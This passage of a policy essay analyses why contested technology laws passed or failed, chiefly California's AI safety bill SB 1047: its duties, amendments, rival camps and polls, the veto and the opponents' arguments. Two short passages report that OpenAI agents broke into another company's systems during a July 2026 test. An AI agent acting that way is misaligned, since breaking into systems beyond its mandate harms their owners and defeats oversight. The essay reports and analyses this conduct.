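The record companies' case was about money. Their trade association calculated that Spotify paid them about $20 per user in 2015 and YouTube paid less than $1. The comparison is unfair to YouTube, because many Spotify users pay for subscriptions and many YouTube users come for something other than music. Still, the gap persuaded many musicians that YouTube was underpaying them.

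A petition against the article eventually collected about five million signatures, roughly a hundred times as many as the one against Clipper. On July 5, 2018, the European Parliament voted 318 to 278 against starting negotiations on its committee's draft. The opponents' victory only reopened the text for amendment, and Parliament approved a revised version that September by 438 to 226.

Supporters of the directive dismissed many of the emails that members of Parliament received as the work of Google or automated accounts. In March 2019, tens of thousands of people marched in European cities, some with signs saying they were not bots. The German edition of Wikipedia shut down for a day that month. Parliament approved the final text on March 26 by 348 to 274.

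The result was closer than it looks from those numbers. Just before the final vote, members voted 317 to 312 against considering amendments, which could have led to a separate vote on Article 17. Several then said they had pressed the wrong button. Their corrections would have reversed the decision, but under Parliament's rules the original result stood.

The directive also needed the support of national governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 19 that voted for it in April represented about 71%, so Germany could have stopped it by abstaining. Germany voted in favour and attached a statement saying it hoped to avoid upload filters where possible.

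Opponents did get some safeguards. The final text exempts nonprofit encyclopedias and sites for sharing open-source software, and puts lighter duties on small platforms less than three years old. It protects quotation, criticism and parody, and gives users a right to complain to a human reviewer. In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld Article 17 partly because of such protections, and ruled that platforms may not use filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Engineers had said that filters could not reliably do this, so the ruling made part of their objection a legal limit, but platforms remained liable.

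### Which explanation fits

| Law | Split among technologists | Identifiable victims | Well-organized rival industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Yes: carriers and some advocates negotiated | No | No |
| FOSTA | Yes: large companies changed sides | Yes | Partly |
| Article 17 | Limited: the main platforms stayed opposed | Partly: musicians and authors | Yes |

A split among technologists is the best explanation for why these laws passed, because it accounts for both CALEA and FOSTA. In both cases lawmakers changed the parts that bothered the largest companies most, which left smaller groups to oppose the bills with less help. The exemptions in Article 17 of the EU copyright directive might have split opponents too, but Wikipedia's German edition protested even though the directive exempted it.

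Victims' testimony was important for FOSTA, but the FBI got CALEA passed with a confidential list of cases. FOSTA's backers also included anti-prostitution groups, which The New Republic argued wanted to eradicate sex work altogether. Sex workers, who said the law made their work more dangerous, had much less influence on Congress.

Only Article 17 clearly supports the explanation about a rival industry. FOSTA's corporate supporters included Disney and Oracle, which was suing Google at the time, but neither competed with Backpage. Even the music industry wavered over Article 17. In February 2019 its trade groups asked negotiators to abandon the article because they disliked the draft, but the record companies later returned to support the final text.

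None of the three conditions guarantees that a law will pass. Key recovery failed despite a split in the industry, the Burr–Feinstein draft failed despite the San Bernardino victims, and SOPA failed despite the film industry's support.

Two splits in three cases is also weak evidence. If half of all technology disputes involved a split, whatever their outcome, three disputes picked at random would include at least two splits half the time. These three are also not a random sample, because they are famous for large opposition that lost. Less famous defeats may have had other causes.

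The split may also have happened because the bills already seemed likely to pass. Berman's side negotiated over CALEA because it expected Congress to pass something. The Internet Association endorsed SESTA after dozens of senators had signed on, when further opposition would have associated its members with Backpage and probably gained them little. Private records of when each company decided it would lose would help settle this, but lobbyists rarely publish them.

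## California's SB 1047: the bill, the two camps and the veto

CALEA and FOSTA both passed after their sponsors changed the parts that large companies liked least. State senator Scott Wiener tried the same approach with SB 1047. His changes mostly won over one leading AI company, and the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7 of that year. He had been attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. Three outside groups sponsored the bill: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a youth organization called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The progressive nonprofit contributed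 a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who could not afford their own.

### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) "covered" a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) somebody else's covered model took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

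The bill was about *critical harm*, which meant any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially helped someone cause it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
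- other harm of comparable severity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

A developer's duties began before it trained the model:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a *safety and security protocol*. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions for things like trade secrets.
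2. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or put it to commercial use.
3. Afterward, it had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included theft of the model's weights and the model doing dangerous things that no user had asked for. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year, and from 2026 an outside auditor had to check the company annually.

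The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model's weights did not have to switch off copies on other people's computers.

Employees could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they reasonably believed that their company was breaking these rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company could not stop or punish them. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut that customer off.

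The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to comply, even before any harm had occurred.

### What Wiener changed, and who asked for it

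The Senate passed an earlier version on May 21 by 32 to 1, with seven abstentions. In June, Wiener clarified who would be liable for modified models and addressed open-source developers' concerns about the shutdown duty, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. The larger changes came on August 15, when the bill left its last Assembly committee.

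Three weeks earlier, on July 23, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had sent that committee a letter listing its demands and saying it would not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). Under the bill, the state could sue a company for failing to meet safety standards even if nothing had gone wrong, and Anthropic thought nobody knew enough yet to write good standards. It wanted each company to write and publish its own safety plan. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker shouldn't be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that developers could train an AI model to refuse to help.

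Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Many of them match Anthropic's requests:

| Subject | Before August 15 | Final bill | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Anthropic, and others worried about overhead |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic, among others |
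| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, among others |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No new criminal penalty | Anthropic, among others |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar threshold | Duties only above $10 million | Anthropic and open-source developers |
| Safety protocol | Full copy sent to the new division | Redacted copy published | Anthropic |
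| Specific tests | Described before training | Recorded before release | Anthropic |
| Prices for computing and models | Uniform price schedule | No rule | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |

Anthropic's letter shows what one company wanted, but it doesn't prove that Wiener made each change to satisfy Anthropic. Calvin attributes the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Brookings (2024) says that misrepresentations of the bill also influenced its final amendments.

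Anthropic had also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, narrower whistleblower protections, and the removal of the rules on computing clusters. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline and the cluster rules, and narrowed the whistleblower rules only for contractors. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed. It now thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

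Astral Codex Ten counts the letter as support, while The American Prospect calls it just short of an endorsement. The second description is closer, because the letter set out the bill's advantages and disadvantages and never asked Newsom to sign it. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late.

The amendments did less to persuade other opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, California Democrats who had already asked Newsom to veto the bill, acknowledged "great improvements" four days after the changes but still told the Assembly's speaker to reject it. They thought that the science of testing AI was too immature and that Congress should deal with the subject (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). FOSTA's sponsors had won over the trade association for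 Google and Facebook with their amendments, whereas Wiener's shifted the position of Anthropic, which already agreed with the bill's aims.

The Assembly approved the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. No votes in the Senate had risen from one in May to nine, even though Wiener had weakened the bill. The bill lost only two yes votes, so most of the increase could have come from senators who abstained in May.

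### The two camps

Andreessen Horowitz led the public campaign against SB 1047. It wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, hired a lobbyist in California for the first time. Both firms said they spoke for small companies, but The American Prospect points out that both had invested in OpenAI.

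Several well-known researchers also opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team; Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor; and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The eight House Democrats who wrote to Newsom on August 15 were Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, announced her opposition the next day. R Street, which also opposes website blocking, was among the groups that asked for a veto on August 28, according to *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) from Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Chamber of Progress also released an AI-generated rock song against the bill.

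The best-known researchers in favour were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. On September 9 at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support, some of them publicly disagreeing with their employers. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill in late August, though he had called Wiener a "pedophile-apologist" in July.

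Other supporters had less to do with AI, including the Service Employees International Union's California branch and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others in entertainment signed a letter to Newsom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Some of the actors probably cared more about AI copying their voices than about biological weapons. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, complained that they simply disliked AI.

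Expert opinion was much less divided over Clipper and SOPA than over SB 1047. Dorothy Denning defended Clipper, but most cryptographers who spoke publicly opposed it, and SOPA's supporters never found a comparable group of engineers to answer the critics of DNS blocking. Politicians could reject both proposals on the experts' authority. Officials who wanted to follow expert opinion on SB 1047 had to choose between Hinton, who supported the bill, and LeCun, who opposed it.

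### The rival polls

Both sides also claimed public support. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the first big poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), in May. Interviewers told 800 likely voters that the proposal would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. They also said that if a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make biological weapons or knock out the power grid, its developer would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. The question included no arguments against the proposal, and 77% supported it.

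A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce in August got a very different result, with only 28% supporting the bill (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The pollster first told voters that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs within five years. It then asked about SB 1047, telling them that small start-ups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats" and that some people expected companies to leave California. It gave no arguments in favour of the bill. The chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came from the bill, but very few start-ups could have spent $100 million training a model.

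In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In September it went further and wrote a poll with Ball, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The question listed the bill's main duties, the new board and the attorney general's power to sue. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

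| Poll, 2024 | People asked | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 California voters | For only | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | California voters | Both | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 California voters | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 California voters | Both | 62% | 25% |

The September result is the most reliable because an opponent of the bill helped write the question. It is also close to the July figure. The 34-point gap between the August and September polls shows how easily wording could change people's answers, probably because few knew much about the bill.

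There was a similar disagreement over who should regulate AI. In Rosenblatt's poll, 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress didn't act, 47% said the state should take the lead, and 34% said only the federal government should act.

A week and a half before the veto, the bill's sponsors published a national poll. According to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), 80% of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign. The poll's description of the bill was nearly the same as the May poll's, so it has the same weakness. These polls measured which side people preferred, not whether they cared enough to call the governor or change their vote. AIPI itself described AI as less prominent than other political issues.

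### What decided the veto

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were mostly technical. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

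Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone really wanted to reject the bill for covering too few models, since opponents had demanded that it spare smaller developers. Newsom did have a point about the text, because even after 2027 the state agency could not have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a computing threshold. He may have minded the threshold less because SB 53 imposed lighter duties, or he may have changed his mind. Either way, the threshold alone probably wasn't enough to make him veto a bill.

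Pressure from national Democrats explains at most part of Newsom's decision. The House members had complained about a lack of evidence, and Newsom wrote that any California rule must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he rejected Lofgren and Eshoo's view that the state should defer to Congress, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". The national Democrats' opposition may have mattered more politically, because with Pelosi and eight House members against the bill, Newsom could veto it without appearing to abandon his party. According to The American Prospect, Pelosi's statement was apparently the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

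Newsom had close ties to the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his 2021 campaign against a recall. One was the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday dinner had embarrassed Newsom during the pandemic. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though that covered dozens of other bills too.

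Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* concludes that a governor with presidential ambitions could not risk alienating such people, but it offers no evidence from inside his office. That year Newsom signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of a trade group that represents Meta and Google, and he signed 17 other AI bills. He had the same friendships when he signed those bills, so friendship alone can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047, though it could have given the bill's opponents better access to him and a more sympathetic hearing.

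That access mattered because a veto was the opponents' "last, best hope", as The American Prospect put it. In mid-September, Newsom watched two AI experts argue about the bill backstage at a Salesforce conference, and said he had gone back and forth between their views. He told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have exaggerated his indecision to please both sides, but if he meant it, a few well-connected opponents could influence him more in September than they had influenced the legislature in August.

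The opposition probably caused the veto. Newsom accepted the bill's aim and rejected the argument that states should not regulate AI, and the legislature had passed the bill by wide margins. Without months of objections from companies, researchers and his own party, he would have had little reason to veto it. The effect of the opposition is less certain here than with SOPA, where dozens of members of Congress changed their public positions in a day, because Newsom's enthusiasm for the technology industry might have led him to veto the bill anyway.

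Supporters had another reason to suspect the industry's influence. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI rules. The first person he named was Fei-Fei Li, who had founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. The legislature did not override the veto before the November 30 deadline.

### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, another broad AI bill that people sometimes mention alongside SB 1047, on March 24, 2025. It would have regulated "high-risk" uses of AI rather than frontier models. A use was high-risk if the system made or heavily influenced an important decision about someone, such as whether they got a job, a loan or a home, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. The bill's main purpose was to prevent discrimination, and it would have applied to the companies using such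 systems as well as those that developed them.

This was close to the kind of regulation that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for leaving out, which was his main technical objection. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it anyway, saying it would burden small companies and start-ups and drive away investment. As of early December 2026, SB 1047 appears to be the only frontier safety bill that a governor has vetoed.

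## The arguments against SB 1047, premise by premise

SB 1047 changed so much in August 2024 that the date of an objection matters. Fei-Fei Li published hers on August 6, nine days before Wiener's largest amendments. OpenAI and Andrew Ng published theirs afterward, so it is fair to judge them against the final text. Brookings distinguishes misrepresentations of the bill from genuine disagreements about how to regulate technology, and the opponents' four main arguments include both.

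### Companies would leave California

OpenAI (2024) made this argument in a letter to Wiener on August 21. With some details that Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz supplied, it goes as follows:

1. The bill would make it more expensive and legally riskier to develop frontier models in California.
2. A developer could avoid this by moving to another state, or by not offering its models in California.
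3. For some companies and engineers, avoiding the bill would be worth more than the talent, investors and customers they gave up.
4. So they would leave, and California would lose part of its lead in AI.

Protocols, tests and audits cost money, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much. The largest fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. The attorney general could also have sought uncapped damages, so a catastrophe could have cost a developer far more.

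The two sides disagreed about whether a company could escape the bill by leaving California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing a "tired argument" and said the bill would still apply to companies elsewhere that served Californians. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, written for the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, added that a company could escape only by giving up all its business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

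But the final text from the California Legislature contains no such rule. It puts duties on anyone who trains a covered model and doesn't mention whether they do business in the state, a gap Wiener could have closed with one sentence. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the same gap in the earlier draft, pointed out that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving. Courts would probably have let California regulate models offered to its residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that law expressly covered pork sold in California, and a court might have hesitated to make a company that trained its models in Texas follow SB 1047's rules about what to do before training.

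(Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would burden trade between states so heavily that it was unconstitutional. That is hard to square with the claim that companies in other states could ignore it.)

There was little evidence that companies would think it worthwhile to leave California. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), Lofgren wrote that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. This is decent evidence that a company will withhold a product from a large market, but not that it will move, and it suggests that European rules can affect a company based elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz listed Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states, but it blamed California's general reputation for being hard on business, which no single bill created.

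SB 53, California's later transparency law, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it has not caused an exodus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the state. This is weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, because the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the law "much narrower than its predecessor". The location of three large companies also doesn't show whether a few founders chose to start in Austin instead.

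The claim that companies would move was a forecast, like the market argument against Clipper, and officials had no figures to contradict it. Nobody in 2024 could demonstrate it the way SOPA's critics could show on a computer that a false DNS answer would fail a signature check.

### Developers would stop publishing their weights

Lofgren's letter of August 7 also has a compact version of the argument about open-weight models:

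1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control what other people do with them.
2. The bill would make the developer liable when other people misused the model.
3. A developer that faces liability for something it can't control will stop publishing weights.
4. Small companies and researchers depend on published models, because they can't afford to train their own.
5. So the bill would hurt them and strengthen the largest companies.

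Nobody seriously disputed that developers lose control of published weights. Bengio (2024) thought this was a reason for regulation in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its developer had forbidden this use but could no longer withdraw the model.

The claim about liability was too broad. Li (2024) wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the original developer would be liable for misuse and that no developer could predict every use. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill didn't ask developers to predict every use, only to deal with a few specific, very serious harms. A developer would not have been liable under SB 1047 for a scammer's emails. Even after a catastrophe, the state would have had to show that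 the developer had broken one of its duties, most of which required only reasonable care.

Mark Surman's version of the objection was more careful because it concerned developers who had tested their models properly. Under the final text, such a developer could still have been liable for a stranger's modifications, but this was fairly unlikely. A court would have considered how good the developer's testing was and how it compared with similar developers' testing, but under the bill these factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for a developer who had been careful but misjudged the risk.

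#### A modified model under the final text

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, pays $200 million for the computing and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads a copy and fine-tunes it to help design viruses. If computing still costs $1 million per 10^24 operations, responsibility depends on how much of it the stranger uses:

| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations | Legal status of the modified copy | Who had to guard against critical harm |
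|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | Unclear | Probably the original company |
| $20 million | 2 × 10^25 | A "derivative" of the original | The original company |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | A new covered model | The stranger |

Gandhi told the House Democrats that responsibility passed to anyone who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning. But it passed only if that person also used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price in the example, that many operations cost $30 million, so someone could spend $20 million and leave the original company responsible. The $10 million threshold would have made no difference until the price of computing fell by two-thirds.

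The $2 million case is the most realistic, since removing a model's safeguards takes little computing. It is also the case the bill's drafting handled worst. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excludes cheaply modified copies. This was probably a mistake, because the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court could still have held the original company responsible, since the bill required it to test for what later modifications might do, and its own model might have "materially enabled" the harm.

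Lofgren was partly right, because the original developer would have kept responsibility for the modifications that most people could afford to make. The bill had included this responsibility from the start. According to the California State Senate's analysis, the spring draft counted a model as hazardous even if its dangerous abilities appeared only after fine-tuning. The August amendments softened the legal standard and added the cost threshold but kept this responsibility.

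#### The "kill switch"

The objection to the shutdown duty no longer applied after the bill was amended. Li and Lofgren both feared that developers would have to be able to shut down published models at any time, so nobody would want to build products on them. Andreessen Horowitz read the early-August draft the same way and compared the shutdown switches to encryption backdoors that hackers could exploit. The comparison is partly fair if developers must be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. But the final text covered only models that the developer controlled, and a company can already turn off its own servers.

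#### Would publication have stopped?

The most careful version of the forecast came in a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, which accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. The reasoning is sound if models keep improving. At some point a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and if people can cheaply remove its safeguards, no amount of care would make publishing the weights reasonable.

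Bengio largely agreed, writing that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The two sides therefore had similar expectations about what the bill might do to the most capable open models, but disagreed about whether that would be a loss. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration that advised against restricting open weights for the time being but recommended that the government monitor the risks. Supporters of the bill could also have cited it, since the bill's main effect on open models would have come later, when those models were more dangerous.

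Lofgren and Eshoo raised a different objection after the amendments. If California stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model, someone in another state could publish one and Californians could download it. The law would then burden California without protecting it. This is a strong argument against relying on one state, but most of the leading American developers were in California, so the state could have affected a large share of new models.

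Developers have continued to publish weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included three open-weight models among its examples of the most capable models as of March 2025: DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3. OpenAI released open-weight models that August. These releases don't show whether Lofgren's prediction was right, because SB 1047 never became law and SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do with modified copies. But two of the three open-weight models in the report came from Chinese companies, which supports Lofgren and Eshoo's doubts about how much a California law could achieve.

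Anyone could check that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, just as anyone could check Blaze's attack on Clipper. But opponents also predicted that developers would respond to the bill by keeping their weights private, and whether they were right would have depended on how strictly courts interpreted "reasonable care".

### The law should target harmful uses

Andrew Ng gave the best statement of this argument in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), published the day after the Assembly passed the amended bill:

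1. A general-purpose technology has countless uses, and whether it is safe depends mostly on the use. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.
2. The maker of the motor cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it.
3. A law that makes the maker liable for the bomb therefore demands the impossible.
4. Legislators can deal with harmful uses directly, as the US Senate did when it passed a bill against deepfake pornography.
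5. So they should regulate applications of AI and leave the models alone.

The comparison between AI models and electric motors works for most uses of AI, but it is less convincing for the harms in SB 1047. An electric motor is easy to get and does little to help someone carry out a bombing, whereas the bill covered only harms to which the model had made a real contribution. A supplier of rare and dangerous chemicals would be a closer comparison, and governments regulate those suppliers.

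Ng was right that no developer can guarantee how people will use its model. The final bill did not ask for a guarantee, though, and as Anthropic had argued, a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. (This works much less well for published weights, where users can train the refusals away.)

Ng's examples of direct regulation were deepfake pornography and fake product reviews. Courts can punish people for these afterward and sometimes compensate the victims. That is little help after a mass killing, and someone willing to commit one already faces the heaviest penalties. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but SB 1047 was meant to stop the people those laws fail to deter. Lofgren and Eshoo suggested a better alternative, controlling the physical tools people need to make weapons. This might work well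 for biological and nuclear weapons, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need only a computer.

A law that regulates uses of AI also works only if there is a user. SB 1047 covered serious harm by models acting with little human oversight, a scenario many people considered far-fetched in 2024. That scenario became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, with no customer involved.

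The amendments could not resolve Ng's objection, because it applied to any bill about frontier models. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, acknowledged that supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse".

#### Too broad or too narrow?

Newsom (2024) accepted part of the argument when he complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he also faulted it for leaving out smaller models, whereas most critics had said it would reach too many developers. Li thought the bill would cripple academic research, although she conceded that academic models were then below the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that it would soon cover many start-ups.

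The two halves of Newsom's complaint are consistent, because if use is what matters, the state should regulate a small model that helps decide who gets a loan and ignore a huge one that writes birthday cards. His complaint is much harder to reconcile with the campaign against the bill. Opponents said they wanted to protect small companies and start-ups, but a law based on use would apply to them too. Virginia's governor vetoed one such bill, HB 2094, partly because it would have burdened them. Ng's newsletter after the veto of SB 1047, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, praised Newsom for insisting on evidence but did not mention his worry that small models would escape regulation.

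Narrowing the bill also created some of the gap that Newsom found. The original bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much computing in 2024. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by Zvi, a blogger who supported the bill, Wiener replaced this with a rule that a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The original wording would have caught a small model that performed like a large one, although perhaps not the specialized models that Newsom had in mind. It was also vaguer, so a start-up would have had more trouble telling whether the bill applied to it.

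Opinion has since moved somewhat toward thresholds. Newsom asked Li and two others to lead the group that produced the *California Report*, which in June 2025 called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommended that officials be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set, which was a more useful response to Newsom's objection than abandoning thresholds.

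The argument about targets differs from the technical objections to Clipper and SOPA because it is mainly a disagreement about where responsibility belongs, and no experiment can settle whether a model is more like a motor or a dangerous chemical.

### Nobody knew how to test the models

The House Democrats who opposed the bill relied heavily on the state of the science. In their letter to Newsom, quoted by Roll Call, they described the methods for understanding AI risks as "still in their infancy". Lofgren had set out the reasoning in more detail a week earlier:

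1. To obey the bill, a developer would have to find out whether its model could cause critical harm.
2. No standard tests existed that could establish this with confidence.
3. The bill would require developers to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not exist yet.
4. There was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and plenty that AI was already causing discrimination and spreading misinformation.
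5. So the bill would impose duties that nobody could reliably meet, in order to prevent harms that might never happen.

The claim about NIST was wrong about the final bill, which only told developers to "consider" industry practice and guidance from NIST and similar bodies. NIST had published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of such models in July 2024. When Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, they left out the NIST claim but repeated that standards and tests were badly underdeveloped.

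They were right about the tests. Almost a year later, Bommasani and colleagues still referred to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". But that didn't mean the state should have waited. In law, reasonable care usually means doing what a sensible person would do with the knowledge available at the time, so a developer that used the best tests of 2025 would not have broken the law just because better ones appeared in 2028. Gandhi pointed out that the leading companies had already promised the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities. Tests that were good enough for that promise were presumably good enough for some kind of legal duty.

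The objection is stronger against two parts of the bill. The first is the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company can promise to run tests without promising that the results will be right, but unreliable tests would have made it hard to know when the ban applied. The second is the requirement for annual outside audits from January 2026. In 2025, a California State Assembly committee delayed a proposed audit requirement in SB 53 until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. So even legislators who favoured audits thought SB 1047's date was at least four years too early.

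Lofgren's point about evidence was reasonable in 2024, when nobody could name a catastrophe that an AI model had caused. But a legislature that waits for such evidence is waiting for a catastrophe, and Newsom said California could not do that. Bommasani and colleagues took a middle position. They wanted policy to rest on evidence, but they counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as harm that had already happened. They also noted that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are.

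Of the four arguments, this one came closest to the engineers' case against SOPA, because it described an existing weakness that experts could check. But PIPA ordered internet providers to do something DNSSEC was designed to prevent, and Congress could resolve that conflict only by changing the bill or the technology. SB 1047 asked developers to do their best with poor testing tools, which could have improved after the bill took effect.

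Safety tests have improved, though unevenly. In late 2024, British and American government institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which would have been unusual two years earlier. The tests were voluntary, and the institutes depended on the companies for access. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more third-party evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators. The July 2026 break-in also happened during an evaluation, so developers still have trouble running some tests safely, let alone interpreting them. Illinois nevertheless passed a law in 2026 that requires annual outside audits, and the first audits should help show whether enough people know how to do them.

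## From veto to rewriting: the state frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026

The experts Newsom appointed the day he vetoed SB 1047 published their final report on June 17, 2025. Over the next thirteen months, California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI safety laws. Opponents killed none of them, but California's and New York's lost many of their strictest duties in the process.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

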